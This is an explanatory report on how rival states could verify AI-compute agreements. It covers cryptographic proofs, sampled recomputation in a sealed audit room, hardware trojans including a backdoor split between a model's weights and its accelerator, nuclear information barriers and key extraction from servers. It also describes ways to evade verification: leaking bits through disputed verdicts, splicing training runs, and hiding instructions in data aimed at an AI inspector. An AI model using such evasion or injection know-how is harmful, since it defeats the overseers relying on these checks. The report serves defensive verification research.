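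However, the prover can now try different messages in private until the hash produces a challenge that lets it cheat. If each attempt had a one-in-two-billion chance of success, a prover making a billion attempts per second would need only about two seconds. The chance of success per attempt must therefore be far smaller than in a live conversation. Solberg puts Sable's at 2⁻¹⁰³, so cheating at the same speed would take hundreds of trillions of years.

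The checking program may also contain a mistake that makes it accept false proofs, and running it on more machines would not help. According to Solberg, Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that implement it. Independent teams could reduce this risk by writing their own checking programs from the same specification.

### What happens if the cryptography fails

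Sum-check with a live verifier works without cryptography, but practical proofs also need commitments, which someone might learn to break. Some systems build commitments from hash functions and others from elliptic curves, which also help protect much of the internet.

A simpler commitment shows what could go wrong. To commit to a number m, the prover picks a random number s and publishes 2ᵐ × 8ˢ. If m is 1 and s is 2, the result is 128. But a prover that knows 8 is 2³ can also get 128 from m = 4 and s = 1, so it could commit to 1 and later claim to have committed to 4. Real systems replace 2 and 8 with points on an elliptic curve, chosen so that nobody should be able to work out the relationship between them. A prover that did work it out could change its data after seeing the verifier's challenges, and so prove false results.

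This possibility became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and report that they do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods, or mention proof systems.

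Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. His advice is about what to replace and does not confirm that someone can forge a proof. If elliptic curves turn out to be weak, the damage would depend on how each system makes its commitments. zkLLM, the system of Liang and colleagues, and *Seal, Then Sample* all use elliptic curves, while Sable, FlashProve and the pre-training proposal use hash functions.

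Developers can usually replace the commitments without redesigning everything else, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes them as largely independent of the interactive part of a proof. The resulting proofs are often larger. Sable's are between 106 and 477 megabytes, hundreds of times larger than zkLLM's. Old proofs are harder to deal with. A proof made before anyone knew of the weaknesses would still be good evidence, but Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and another group may have found them earlier.

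Switching to a post-quantum method does not remove all the risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not protecting any production systems. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), which covers the US government's advice to replace vulnerable cryptography, stresses being able to change algorithms quickly over trusting any one of them. A verification agreement that will last for decades needs the same flexibility.

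### Correct results that leak secrets

A valid proof means that the output is correct, but the machine could still have leaked confidential data. For example, an altered accelerator could compute and prove a correct answer while sending the model's weights to an outside address.

A proof can itself leak information. Sable's proofs reveal some values from inside the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose the weights of a secret model. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. Zero-knowledge proofs prevent this kind of leak, but only if the prover's machine generates truly random noise. A trojan could replace the noise with part of a secret, and an accomplice who knew how to read it could recover the secret from a proof that passes every check.

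## Third view: recomputing random samples on other machines

A verifier who doubts an answer can recompute it on a different machine. This requires neither an honest signature from the prover's chip nor a mathematical proof, but repeating everything would take a second data centre as large as the first. Supporters of recomputation would therefore repeat only a small random sample, using machines from several makers because a machine with the same alteration might give the same wrong answer.

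Cankaya gives the fullest version of this view in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya argues that rival states can check each other's data centres without any chip that both of them trust. Each state would build its own trusted checking machine, and a verdict would count only if the machines agreed. Cankaya urges researchers to give much lower priority to designing processors that both sides could trust. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried to design such processors for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

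Both states still have to inspect some of the parts that carry data between the machines, but these parts contain no logic. The simplest fibre splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The scheme is meant to work with accelerators that are already installed. Cankaya wants the added equipment to be ready within months and to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system.

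### Earlier systems made from untrusted parts

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in 2011 how a weak computer can settle a dispute between two powerful ones. In their method, called refereed delegation, the weak computer acts as referee and gives the same program to two servers. It accepts the result if their answers match, and otherwise looks for the first step at which their computations diverged.

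Suppose the program starts with 3 and repeats one step four times: double the number and add 1. An honest server gets 7, 15, 31 and 63. A dishonest one reports 7, 16, 33 and 67. The referee asks both for their value after the second step and gets 15 and 16, so their results first differed at that step or earlier. Both give 7 for the first step. The referee then only has to calculate 2 × 7 + 1, which is 15, to know which server cheated. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so a program with a million steps takes about 20 questions. The servers must commit to their intermediate values before the questions start.

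The method works if at least one server is honest, even if the referee does not know which. But if both servers give the same wrong answer, the referee has no disagreement to investigate and misses the error. Verde, a recent system, applies the method to machine learning. It controls the order of arithmetic operations so that several NVIDIA GPU models produce identical results.

Other researchers put the trusted checker inside the computer. Cankaya describes SAFER PATH, in which a small trusted component manages a program's execution across banks of ordinary processors that may contain trojans. The design's security depends on the processors being physically different. The prototype demonstrated the mechanism, but it did not demonstrate this diversity because it used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA.

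TrustGuard needs only one untrusted processor. A simple device called a sentry sits between the processor and the outside world, repeats the processor's arithmetic, and holds back each output until it has checked everything the output depends on. The processor still does the complicated work of scheduling instructions and managing memory, so the sentry can be small. Its design is only 3,543 lines of code.

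Myst, which Mavroudis and colleagues described in 2017, protects secret keys in a similar way. It divides a key among many chips that must cooperate to sign a message, and the key stays secret if at least one chip is uncompromised. The prototype used 120 smart-card chips.

Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert showed in 2016 that testing can limit trojans even when one untrusted factory makes nearly all the parts. A trojan might count the chip's runs and stay inactive until the tests are over. They test the chip a secret random number of times, between 1 and t, and then use it at most n times. A trojan set to act at a particular count will pass the tests and still act during use for at most n of the t possible test lengths, so its chance of success is at most n/t. For a chip tested up to a million times and used a thousand times, that is 0.1%. Combining several chips lowers this chance further.

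A trojan might instead activate only on a particular input. To prevent this, a small trusted circuit splits each input into random-looking pieces and gives each part of the device only some of them. The guarantee holds for only n uses, so the method is poorly suited to accelerators that run continuously.

### One audit, step by step

In Cankaya's scheme, network taps hash the monitored machines' traffic as it passes, long before an audit. The verifier receives the hashes. The prover keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list that matches the hashes to particular jobs.

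Suppose the verifier wants to check an answer that a language model gave last March. The audit has six steps:

1. The verifier picks a hash at random from the March record and sends it to a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. The link carries light in one direction only, so nothing can leave through it.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the hash, the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the calculation exactly.
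3. Fibre splitters pass identical copies to at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They have different suppliers, hardware and software.
4. Each cluster checks the data against the hash and the manifest. It then repeats the calculation and compares its result with the recorded answer.
5. Each cluster screens the job against the agreement, for instance by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
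6. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, a short message leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy. For an honest job, it might contain only the hash that the verifier asked about.

The recorded hash commits the prover to its data, so a prover that cannot produce matching data in the second step fails the audit outright. If the clusters cannot reproduce a result, an investigation has to determine whether the cause was a fault or cheating. If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released, and this also leads to an investigation.

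That last rule lets the verifier's cluster leak information by deliberately disagreeing, since the missing verdict would be a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and proposes a limit on such faults. The limit would have to be strict, because a cluster that could choose which of 1,024 audits to spoil could convey ten bits with a single fault.

The sealed room has a precedent in arms control. Radiation measurements of nuclear warheads would reveal secrets about their design, so a system called CIVET analysed the measurements and gave inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result. However, CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware, while the clusters in an AI audit have to run large models and whatever screening programs the two sides agree on.

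The fifth step can require judgement, because repeating a job shows what the machines computed but not whether, for example, an approved model was helping with fraud. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the sampled data inside the room. One existing design, *Agentic Witnessing*, limits what the inspector can reveal by allowing it to return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The prover could hide instructions to the inspector in the data, so the inspector's opinion is weaker evidence than a matching calculation.

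### Why the fast machine does not see the claimed answer

Repeating a large model's work in a reasonable time usually takes an accelerator, which is too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into a fast accelerator, the executor, which does the arithmetic, and a small trusted device, the instructor. The instructor sends the executor only the inputs, keeps the recorded answer to itself, and compares that answer with the executor's result.

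Suppose the prover recorded 7 × 8 as 54. If the instructor sent the executor both the problem and the recorded answer, a compromised executor could return 54 without calculating anything, and the answers would match. An executor that receives only the problem can't copy the recorded answer, and if it does the multiplication, it returns 56, which exposes the false record.

Recomputing random samples works only if the answer is hard to guess. A compromised executor would guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time. Cankaya's example instead compares an activation tensor, a large array of intermediate values from inside the model.

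But the prover still chooses the inputs and could hide the false answer in them for a compromised executor to find. A trojan in both the prover's accelerator and the executor could also make both produce the same wrong answer from the same inputs. Withholding the answer therefore protects best when the executor comes from a maker the prover cannot influence.

The instructor performs only a few simple tasks, such as comparing bits and checking that both sides have signed a program before it runs. Its owner could build it from an FPGA and prove mathematically that the design is correct, which would be impractical for an accelerator.

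### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the prover's recorded items is false and the verifier picks n items at random. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − p, so all n are honest with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false item is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The imagined survey of 300 chip designs used the same arithmetic. If 1% of the items are false, 300 samples have a 95.1% chance of catching at least one. So if all 300 are clean, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the items are false. With n clean samples, the upper limit on the false share at the same confidence is about 3/n.

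The total number of items does not appear in the formula. Three hundred clean samples support the same conclusion about a cluster that ran a million jobs as about one that ran a trillion. The first four columns below follow Cankaya's calculations, and the last applies the same formula to much rarer cheating:

| Samples checked | False share ruled out if all are clean (95% confidence) | Chance of catching 1% false | Chance of catching 0.1% false | Chance of catching one in a million |
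|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | nearly 100% | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 1% |

Sampling reliably detects widespread cheating but will usually miss a single false result among many. If one result in a million is false, 3,000 samples will miss it 99.7% of the time, and the verifier would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of catching it. That result might be a faked safety test, so the verifier should recompute every result of that importance and use sampling only for routine work.

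The formula also limits only the share of the work that could be false, so larger clusters need more samples when the danger depends on the amount of computation. One percent of the work is ten accelerators' worth in a cluster of 1,000, but 1,000 accelerators' worth in a cluster of 100,000, which may be enough for a serious violation. To hold the larger cluster to ten accelerators' worth of false work, the verifier would need to rule out a share of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 samples.

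Jobs also differ in size. If one false job uses as much computation as a million ordinary requests, a verifier who samples all jobs with equal probability will almost certainly miss it. The verifier could instead divide all jobs into pieces of similar size and sample the pieces. Cankaya also favours small units, such as a single pass through the model, because each check then takes less computation.

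The same scheme can use proofs instead of recomputation. Cankaya would switch to proofs if they became practical enough, because the verifier's machines would then never handle the prover's secrets. The draft considers 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day and assumes that each proof takes as long as zkLLM's did for a model with 13 billion parameters. One hundred GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet, could then prove about 11,000 answers a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could rule out that more than 0.028% of answers were false, after checking one request in 1.6 million. Cankaya extrapolates from zkLLM's results on smaller models and expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger.

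Training is harder to sample because each step builds on the one before. Baker and colleagues describe a prover that joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one run. Almost every sample would match, because only the joins are false. If there is one join among 100,000 segments, 300 random samples have a 0.3% chance of finding it. A test that takes little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights, could be run on every segment and would be more likely to find the join.

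A matching result also does not prove that the prover ran the declared program. A prover could submit "training" code that only copies finished weights hidden in the data, and the verifier's machines would copy them too. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues would require the run to start from verifiably random weights and take its data in a verifiably random order, and would check that the code has the structure of real training. Few experiments have tested these defences, and a random data order is incompatible with training in which the model generates new data as it learns.

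### Deterring a prover that fears discovery

Cankaya argues that under a treaty, a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time it cheats, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. A 95% chance of detection is therefore more useful for a treaty than for a bank vault, where a thief who gets in once has succeeded. Cankaya draws on the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who developed a theory of security against covert adversaries. In Cankaya's summary, an adversary has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

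If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter it. If the state falsifies 0.1% of its records, a verifier who checks 300 random samples has a 26% chance of catching it. If it falsifies only 0.01%, the chance is 3%, which is too low. But if the verifier repeats the audit every day and the cheating continues, the chance reaches 59% after 30 days and more than 99.99% after a year.

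Deterrence is strongest against long violations, such as serving a forbidden model every day, and weaker against short ones with a large payoff. A state that expects a decisive advantage within a month may not care what the verifier discovers after that. Deterrence also depends on a penalty that someone will actually impose, and a prover has less to fear if it can blame a mismatch on faulty hardware.

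Cankaya acknowledges that a state acting as the prover could secretly build a copy of the verification system and try attacks on it, then use only those that work reliably. The verifier can respond by adding other detection methods, since the prover has to evade all of them at once. It could also keep some of its tests secret, which would make an accurate copy harder to build.

### When the checkers share a flaw

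The main objection to recomputation is that machines from different makers may still have the same flaw. The prover's own cluster gives the verifier no protection, since it may accept whatever the prover wants. If the verifier's cluster and the third party's each have an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that the prover can exploit, the chance that both do is 1%. A further 5% chance that a common supplier put the same flaw in both would raise the total to about 6%. Adding another cluster with parts from that supplier could not bring the total below 5%.

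Shared suppliers are hard to avoid. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, and competing designers may buy the same circuit blocks and use the same design software. Even people working separately can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently from the same specification, and found that different programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Makers of aircraft and spacecraft have long compared the outputs of redundant computers, but mostly to catch accidental faults, whereas an attacker can look for a flaw the computers share.

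Cankaya agrees that the method depends on avoiding shared weaknesses. The clusters would need independently sourced components and as little common code and design as possible. This is easier in the sealed room than in the data centre, because the room handles only a small sample and no customer is waiting for the result. A state could therefore use slow, domestically made chips there. Cankaya proposes that each state distrust any chip it did not both manufacture and assemble domestically.

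Because all the clusters must agree, a false result can pass only if the verifier's own cluster accepts it. The verifier does not need to trust the other two, and a flaw they share could delay an audit but could not clear a cheating prover. This narrows the objection to whether a state can build one slow checking machine that its rival has not compromised. Building one is much easier than agreeing on a machine that both sides trust, but Cankaya notes that securing a supply chain even for one country's own use takes years and expensive infrastructure. States without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally.

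A verifier may also want to use the prover's type of accelerator, since results are easiest to reproduce on the same hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to detect a backdoor in these chips. The prover could convert its code to also run on the verifier's hardware. The verifier could compare physical measurements, such as power draw, with a model of how the chip should behave. It could also imitate the chip in software, though an expert they interviewed estimated that this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip.

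Random sampling makes even that much computation practical for some work. In Cankaya's example of 17 billion requests a day, imitating the chip for 3,000 of them would take as much computation as answering 30 million, or about 0.2% of the day's work. The method is impractical for whole training steps. Imitating a single ten-second step on 10,000 accelerators would take as much computation as running one accelerator for about 32 years, so the verifier could check only small pieces of the step.

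If someone discovers a flaw in all the clusters two years after an audit, the verifier can still use the stored records to repeat old samples on repaired machines. A prover that exploits a shared flaw therefore risks being caught for as long as the agreement requires the data to be kept.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from MIRI, calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust for these checks "a tall order". Scher and Thiergart rate a mutually trusted data centre as moderately feasible, estimate that it would take one to six years to develop, and warn that it might require new AI chips. Their main worry is leaks, because recomputation exposes a model's weights and code, which could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest limiting how much information can leave the site and employing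 staff who have little contact with the outside world, as a simpler alternative to more secure chips.

Cankaya's draft does not name that report, but it removes the requirement that both sides trust the same machines. The prover need not trust the verifier's cluster, because it can see every message that cluster sends and compare it with its own cluster's result. This answers the doubt about official messages but does not rule out hidden signals that escape some other way, and using more clusters increases that risk. If the two clusters that the prover does not control each independently have a 10% chance of containing a device for such signals, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%.

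Cankaya accepts that the prover can tolerate practically no leakage from the room. The room might hold only three server racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a whole data centre. But the draft leaves open how to power the clusters securely, how to install them, and which device should feed in the data. Scher and Thiergart's doubt therefore still applies to the building, even if it no longer applies to the chips.

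### Combining recomputation with other checks

Baker and colleagues make recomputation one part of a larger system. It would confirm the jobs the prover declares, while power meters and other sensors would help show whether those jobs account for all the work done. Network taps, security features inside the chips and human sources such as whistleblowers would provide separate evidence. Their version of the sealed room is a "trusted cluster", where the verifier supplies and secures the computers, and the prover controls the surroundings and limits the information that leaves.

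The human sources could help detect flaws that the checking machines share. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and the company tests for anomalies. Any of them could report a trojan that every checking machine would miss. But such secrets can be kept, as the owners of Crypto AG did for decades with its rigged machines. Automation could also leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

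Baker and colleagues think checks from outside the chip, including recomputation, are most suitable when a small amount of hidden work would do little harm, which they expect mainly in the early years of an agreement. As AI developers learn to do more with less computation, the share of computation that a verifier can safely overlook will shrink. More precise features inside the chips might then become necessary, if anyone can make them secure.

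Harack and colleagues propose instead to put simple monitoring devices in each data centre and run the confidential checks in a separate data centre that both sides have verified. One shared site would be easier to guard than a sealed room in every facility. But both sides would have to accept the same machines, a requirement Cankaya tries to avoid, and the prover might have to send its secrets off-site. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals for difficult conditions, assuming, for example, that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency and that agreements may have to cover secret military uses of AI.

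Amodo has begun testing parts of these systems. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on H200 accelerators, using DiFR, a method for comparing results despite small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to confirm that a machine has erased its memory. It has not yet reported results from the pilot. A test on one company's accelerators would also not show whether machines from rival makers can check each other.

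The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test aimed more directly at finding weaknesses. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. According to Amodo, that team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

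## Can a chip be shown to be clean and keep its key secret?

A signed report from a chip is reliable only if nobody has altered the chip's circuits and nobody else has a copy of its key. Cankaya's scheme for recomputing random samples is designed to avoid both conditions by having each state rely only on verification machines it built itself. The scheme is worth the effort only if the conditions are hard to meet, and so far they are. No laboratory can show that an AI accelerator is free of trojans, and researchers have extracted signing keys from modern servers with less than $1,000 of equipment.

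### Trojans that escape inspection

In 2013, Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson described a trojan that adds no parts to a chip. Factories mix tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how it conducts. A factory that changes the dopants in a few transistors can make part of a circuit always give the same output. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, so an ordinary image of the chip still matches the designer's layout.

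Becker and his co-authors applied this idea to the published design of Intel's random number generator. A 128-bit key from the generator should have 2¹²⁸ equally likely values. The altered circuit could leave only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which a computer can try in minutes. The generator encrypts its output, so the numbers still pass standard statistical tests. When the chip starts, a self-test also compares a 32-bit checksum with the correct one. About one altered setting in 4.3 billion passes this test by chance, and an attacker can search for one that does. If a verifier chose its audit samples with such a generator, the prover might be able to predict them.

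In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal changed dopants, so Cankaya's description of dopant trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy is a little too strong. The difficulty is doing this for a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs. One reason is that good images of the layer where the wires meet the transistors cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

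A2, a trojan that a University of Michigan team presented in 2016, escapes tests that run programs on a chip and check the results. It is about as small as a single logic gate and contains a capacitor, which stores charge. Each time a particular nearby wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and some then leaks away. Suppose each switch adds 3 units, 1 unit leaks away per clock tick, and the trojan acts when the capacitor holds 100 units. If the wire switches on every tick, the capacitor gains 2 units a tick and reaches 100 after 50 ticks. If the wire switches only once every ten ticks, the 3 units leak away before the next switch, so the charge never builds up.

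Ordinary programs and tests are very unlikely to switch the right wire often enough to fill the capacitor. When it fills, the trojan changes one stored bit, which gives a program the privileges of the operating system. The Michigan team had a processor manufactured with the trojan, then activated the trojan from an ordinary user's program. An attacker would need access to the chip's layout at the factory and, later, permission to run a program on the chip. Simulating the design would not reveal the trojan, because the factory adds it after the design is finished.

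Some trojans target AI directly. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the accelerator that runs it. The attacker adjusts the weights so that up to three of the model's neurons produce unusually high values when an image contains a certain mark, such as a red square. The model by itself still classifies the marked image correctly, but on the altered accelerator, one small circuit monitors a few bits of those values. When it detects the mark, another circuit changes the model's final scores so that a wrong answer scores highest.

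The attack worked on every marked image in three standard image collections and almost all in a fourth, with little effect on unmarked images. A model that passes a safety test on one machine may therefore be unsafe on another. Testers who examine the weights on their own computers will not find a complete backdoor, because half of it is in the chip. The attacker needs to alter both the model and the chip. A company that builds custom hardware for a customer's model could do both.

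Amgain and colleagues studied specialised chips for small devices and left GPUs out of scope. They argue that hardware tests would miss the trojan, which can add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power draw, but they did not run such tests. According to *Two Countermeasures*, measurements of power draw and similar signals can typically detect a trojan only if it is at least 0.01% to 0.1% of the size of the original design. A 0.01% trojan is at the bottom of that range, so Amgain and colleagues' argument is plausible but not certain. A trojan could be a far smaller share of a large accelerator. A thousand extra transistors in NVIDIA's Blackwell, which has 208 billion, would be about one in 200 million.

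Recomputation is more likely to catch this trojan, because an unaltered machine would classify the marked image correctly and the two answers would differ. But the verifier has to sample a marked image, which is unlikely if the mark is rare.

### Comparing a finished chip with its design

An inspector who has a chip's design file can take the chip apart and compare it with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). One team made small changes to the layouts to stand in for trojans. The other team photographed the finished chips from the back with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the layouts, cell by cell. A cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one simple operation.

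The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three they missed were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000, and a person has to examine each one. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested that machine learning could probably improve the software enough to catch the changes it had missed. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to see whether better tools would be enough. Their software averages many copies of each type of cell to remove noise, then compares the positions of the vias, the small metal connections between layers. It found every planted change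 on all four chips. It raised fewer false alarms than the earlier software on three of them, but more on the 65-nanometre chip, where it misidentified bright specks as vias.

However, Dorschel and colleagues also found pairs of cells that look the same in these images but perform different operations. In most pairs the operations are opposites. For example, one cell passes on its input unchanged and the other turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Such pairs exist in all four generations and are most common in the smallest. The earlier study planted few changes, and none of them used the pairs that look most alike, so its success in finding every change is weak evidence that the method would catch an attacker who knows which cells look alike.

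Replacing one cell with another that outputs the opposite value can be enough for an attack. Suppose a chip lets a program change protected settings only if a permission check returns 1. If someone inverts that signal, the chip will give access to exactly the programs it should refuse. Dorschel and colleagues used lookalike cells to design a working backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor. The backdoor gives a program privileges it should not have, and this type of imaging would not reveal it. One person who can edit the design file, either at the factory or on its way there, could make the change without the factory's cooperation.

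Sharper images may not solve this problem, because it comes mostly from the cells themselves. Microscopy that shows dopants could distinguish some of the pairs, and electrical tests might too, but Dorschel and colleagues did not try either. They recommend that designers avoid the lookalike cells, a change that would make a chip only slightly larger or slower. This is a convincing defence for future chips, but it does not help with the accelerators already in data centres.

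A verifier in another state would also struggle to make this comparison, because it destroys the chip and requires the complete design file, one of a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. A match shows only that the factory followed the file. The hidden function in the ProASIC3 was part of Actel's own design, so that chip would have passed the comparison.

Taking a few chips apart destroys them, but it can reveal a lot about other chips of the same design. A factory prints all of them with the same set of masks, the stencils for each layer, so a trojan in the masks will be in every chip. However, taking samples apart reveals nothing about a single chip that someone swapped during delivery.

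X-rays could in principle examine a chip without destroying it. Dorschel and colleagues note that this currently either requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, or produces images with too little detail. In 2024 a team at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used a synchrotron to image part of a modern commercial processor at a resolution of about 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. But the team first had to cut out a piece only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and a large AI chip has tens of millions of times the area of that piece.

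None of these studies covers a complete accelerator of the kind used to train large models. Factories make those chips with processes several generations beyond 28 nanometres, so the features are smaller, and more of the cells will look alike if the trend Dorschel and colleagues found continues.

### Electronics for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem since the 1980s, with much simpler machines. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, without learning its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the warhead's radiation and displays only whether it passes. CIVET, one of the earliest, was the model for Cankaya's sealed room.

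The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure the device does not leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure the host has not rigged it to pass a fake warhead. Each side wants to examine the device thoroughly and in private, but each suspects the other of altering it during such an examination.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews three decades of such devices. CIVET used a 16-bit Intel processor and a programmable chip. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built TRIS, which compares an object's gamma radiation with that of a reference warhead and uses two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure. A later American system ran a version of Windows XP.

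These devices could measure radiation well enough, but Kütt and Glaser conclude that no device has ever satisfied a host enough to let it measure secret objects while also giving an inspector high confidence in the result. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics, because neither side could rule out hidden switches or leaks. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) describe one response. Russia's nuclear weapons institute in Snezhinsk evaluated a "trusted processor" that Sandia had developed for information barriers, then set about developing its own.

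Kütt and Glaser tried building an information barrier with a processor too old to have been sabotaged for that use. They chose an Apple IIe from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its full circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. A saboteur would have had to foresee this use before anyone had thought of it, and hide a flaw that has still not been found.

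The Apple sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with those of the reference object. Half of the 300 measurements were on the reference object and half were on one with a slightly different mix of radioactive material, and the two groups' results did not overlap. The tests used weak laboratory sources, but each measurement would take two to three minutes with a real warhead.

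An old processor still leaves some doubt, because a host could put a modern chip inside an old package, as counterfeiters relabel parts, and because the machine also contains memory and other chips. Kütt and Glaser plan to explore ways to confirm the design with x-ray microscopy, and they also suggest establishing the age of the parts. Confirming the design is feasible for a chip with 4,237 transistors, but Blackwell has about 49 million times as many.

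Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, went further and removed the processor. Their device fires neutrons at an object and counts those that arrive within agreed periods, which depend on the isotopes in the object. The circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to x-ray or cut open. Only 15 carry the raw signal, so a host worried about leaks can concentrate on those. A row of lights shows the count as a binary number. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

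Even this does not make the device provably clean. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out how the two sides would certify the circuit, and they leave the detector, the power supply and the cables to future work.

A different approach is to test whether a device changed while it was out of the inspector's hands. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection, and the host stored it between uses. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, assume that a host with this much access can defeat seals, locks and passwords. They propose that the inspector run the device with a secret series of random settings before handing it over,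 then repeat the series when it comes back.

Radiation counts vary by chance, so the two measurements will never match exactly. For each energy range, the inspector squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. If the counts are 100 and 110, the result is 100 / 210, or about 0.5, which is normal. If they are 10,000 and 11,000, the difference is still 10% of the first count, but the result is about 48, which chance would almost never produce.

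Vavrek and colleagues used this method to detect two attacks on a working detector. In one, the altered software added false counts only when the host expected an inspection. Hashing the detector's own program would have missed both attacks, because they changed a software library that the program used. But the method works only if the random settings activate the malicious change, so it would be unlikely to find a trojan with a rare trigger. It also can't reveal a trojan that was already there during the first run.

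Cankaya sums up this history with a quotation from "one review": there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research article rather than a review. It proposes a method that protects a warhead's secrets without relying on electronics or software, so the team had some reason to be pessimistic about electronics. But Kütt and Glaser reached a similar conclusion in 2019, and Vavrek and colleagues still called the problem open in 2024. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current inspection techniques cannot rule out hidden logic among millions of microscopic transistors. All of them were promoting alternatives too, but nobody appears to have produced a counterexample.

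This history favours Cankaya's division of labour for AI verification. Two rival states might eventually agree that a fibre splitter or a circuit of 500 parts is clean. Rival states have never agreed that an inspection device's processor is clean, even though such a processor needs far less computing power than an accelerator.

### Extracting keys from servers

Attestation requires a chip that is clean and that also keeps its key secret from an owner who can open the server. Four attacks since December 2024 have shown how hard keeping the key secret is. All four exploit the memory modules, which sit outside the processor and plug into slots on the circuit board.

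Processors with confidential computing encrypt everything they store in these modules. Early versions of SGX, Intel's system for protecting individual programs, also kept counters that showed whether someone had replaced the data with an older copy. The counters took up space and time and limited the protected memory to a few hundred megabytes at most. Intel left them out of its later server processors so that customers could protect hundreds of gigabytes. AMD's confidential computing system, SEV-SNP, does not have them either.

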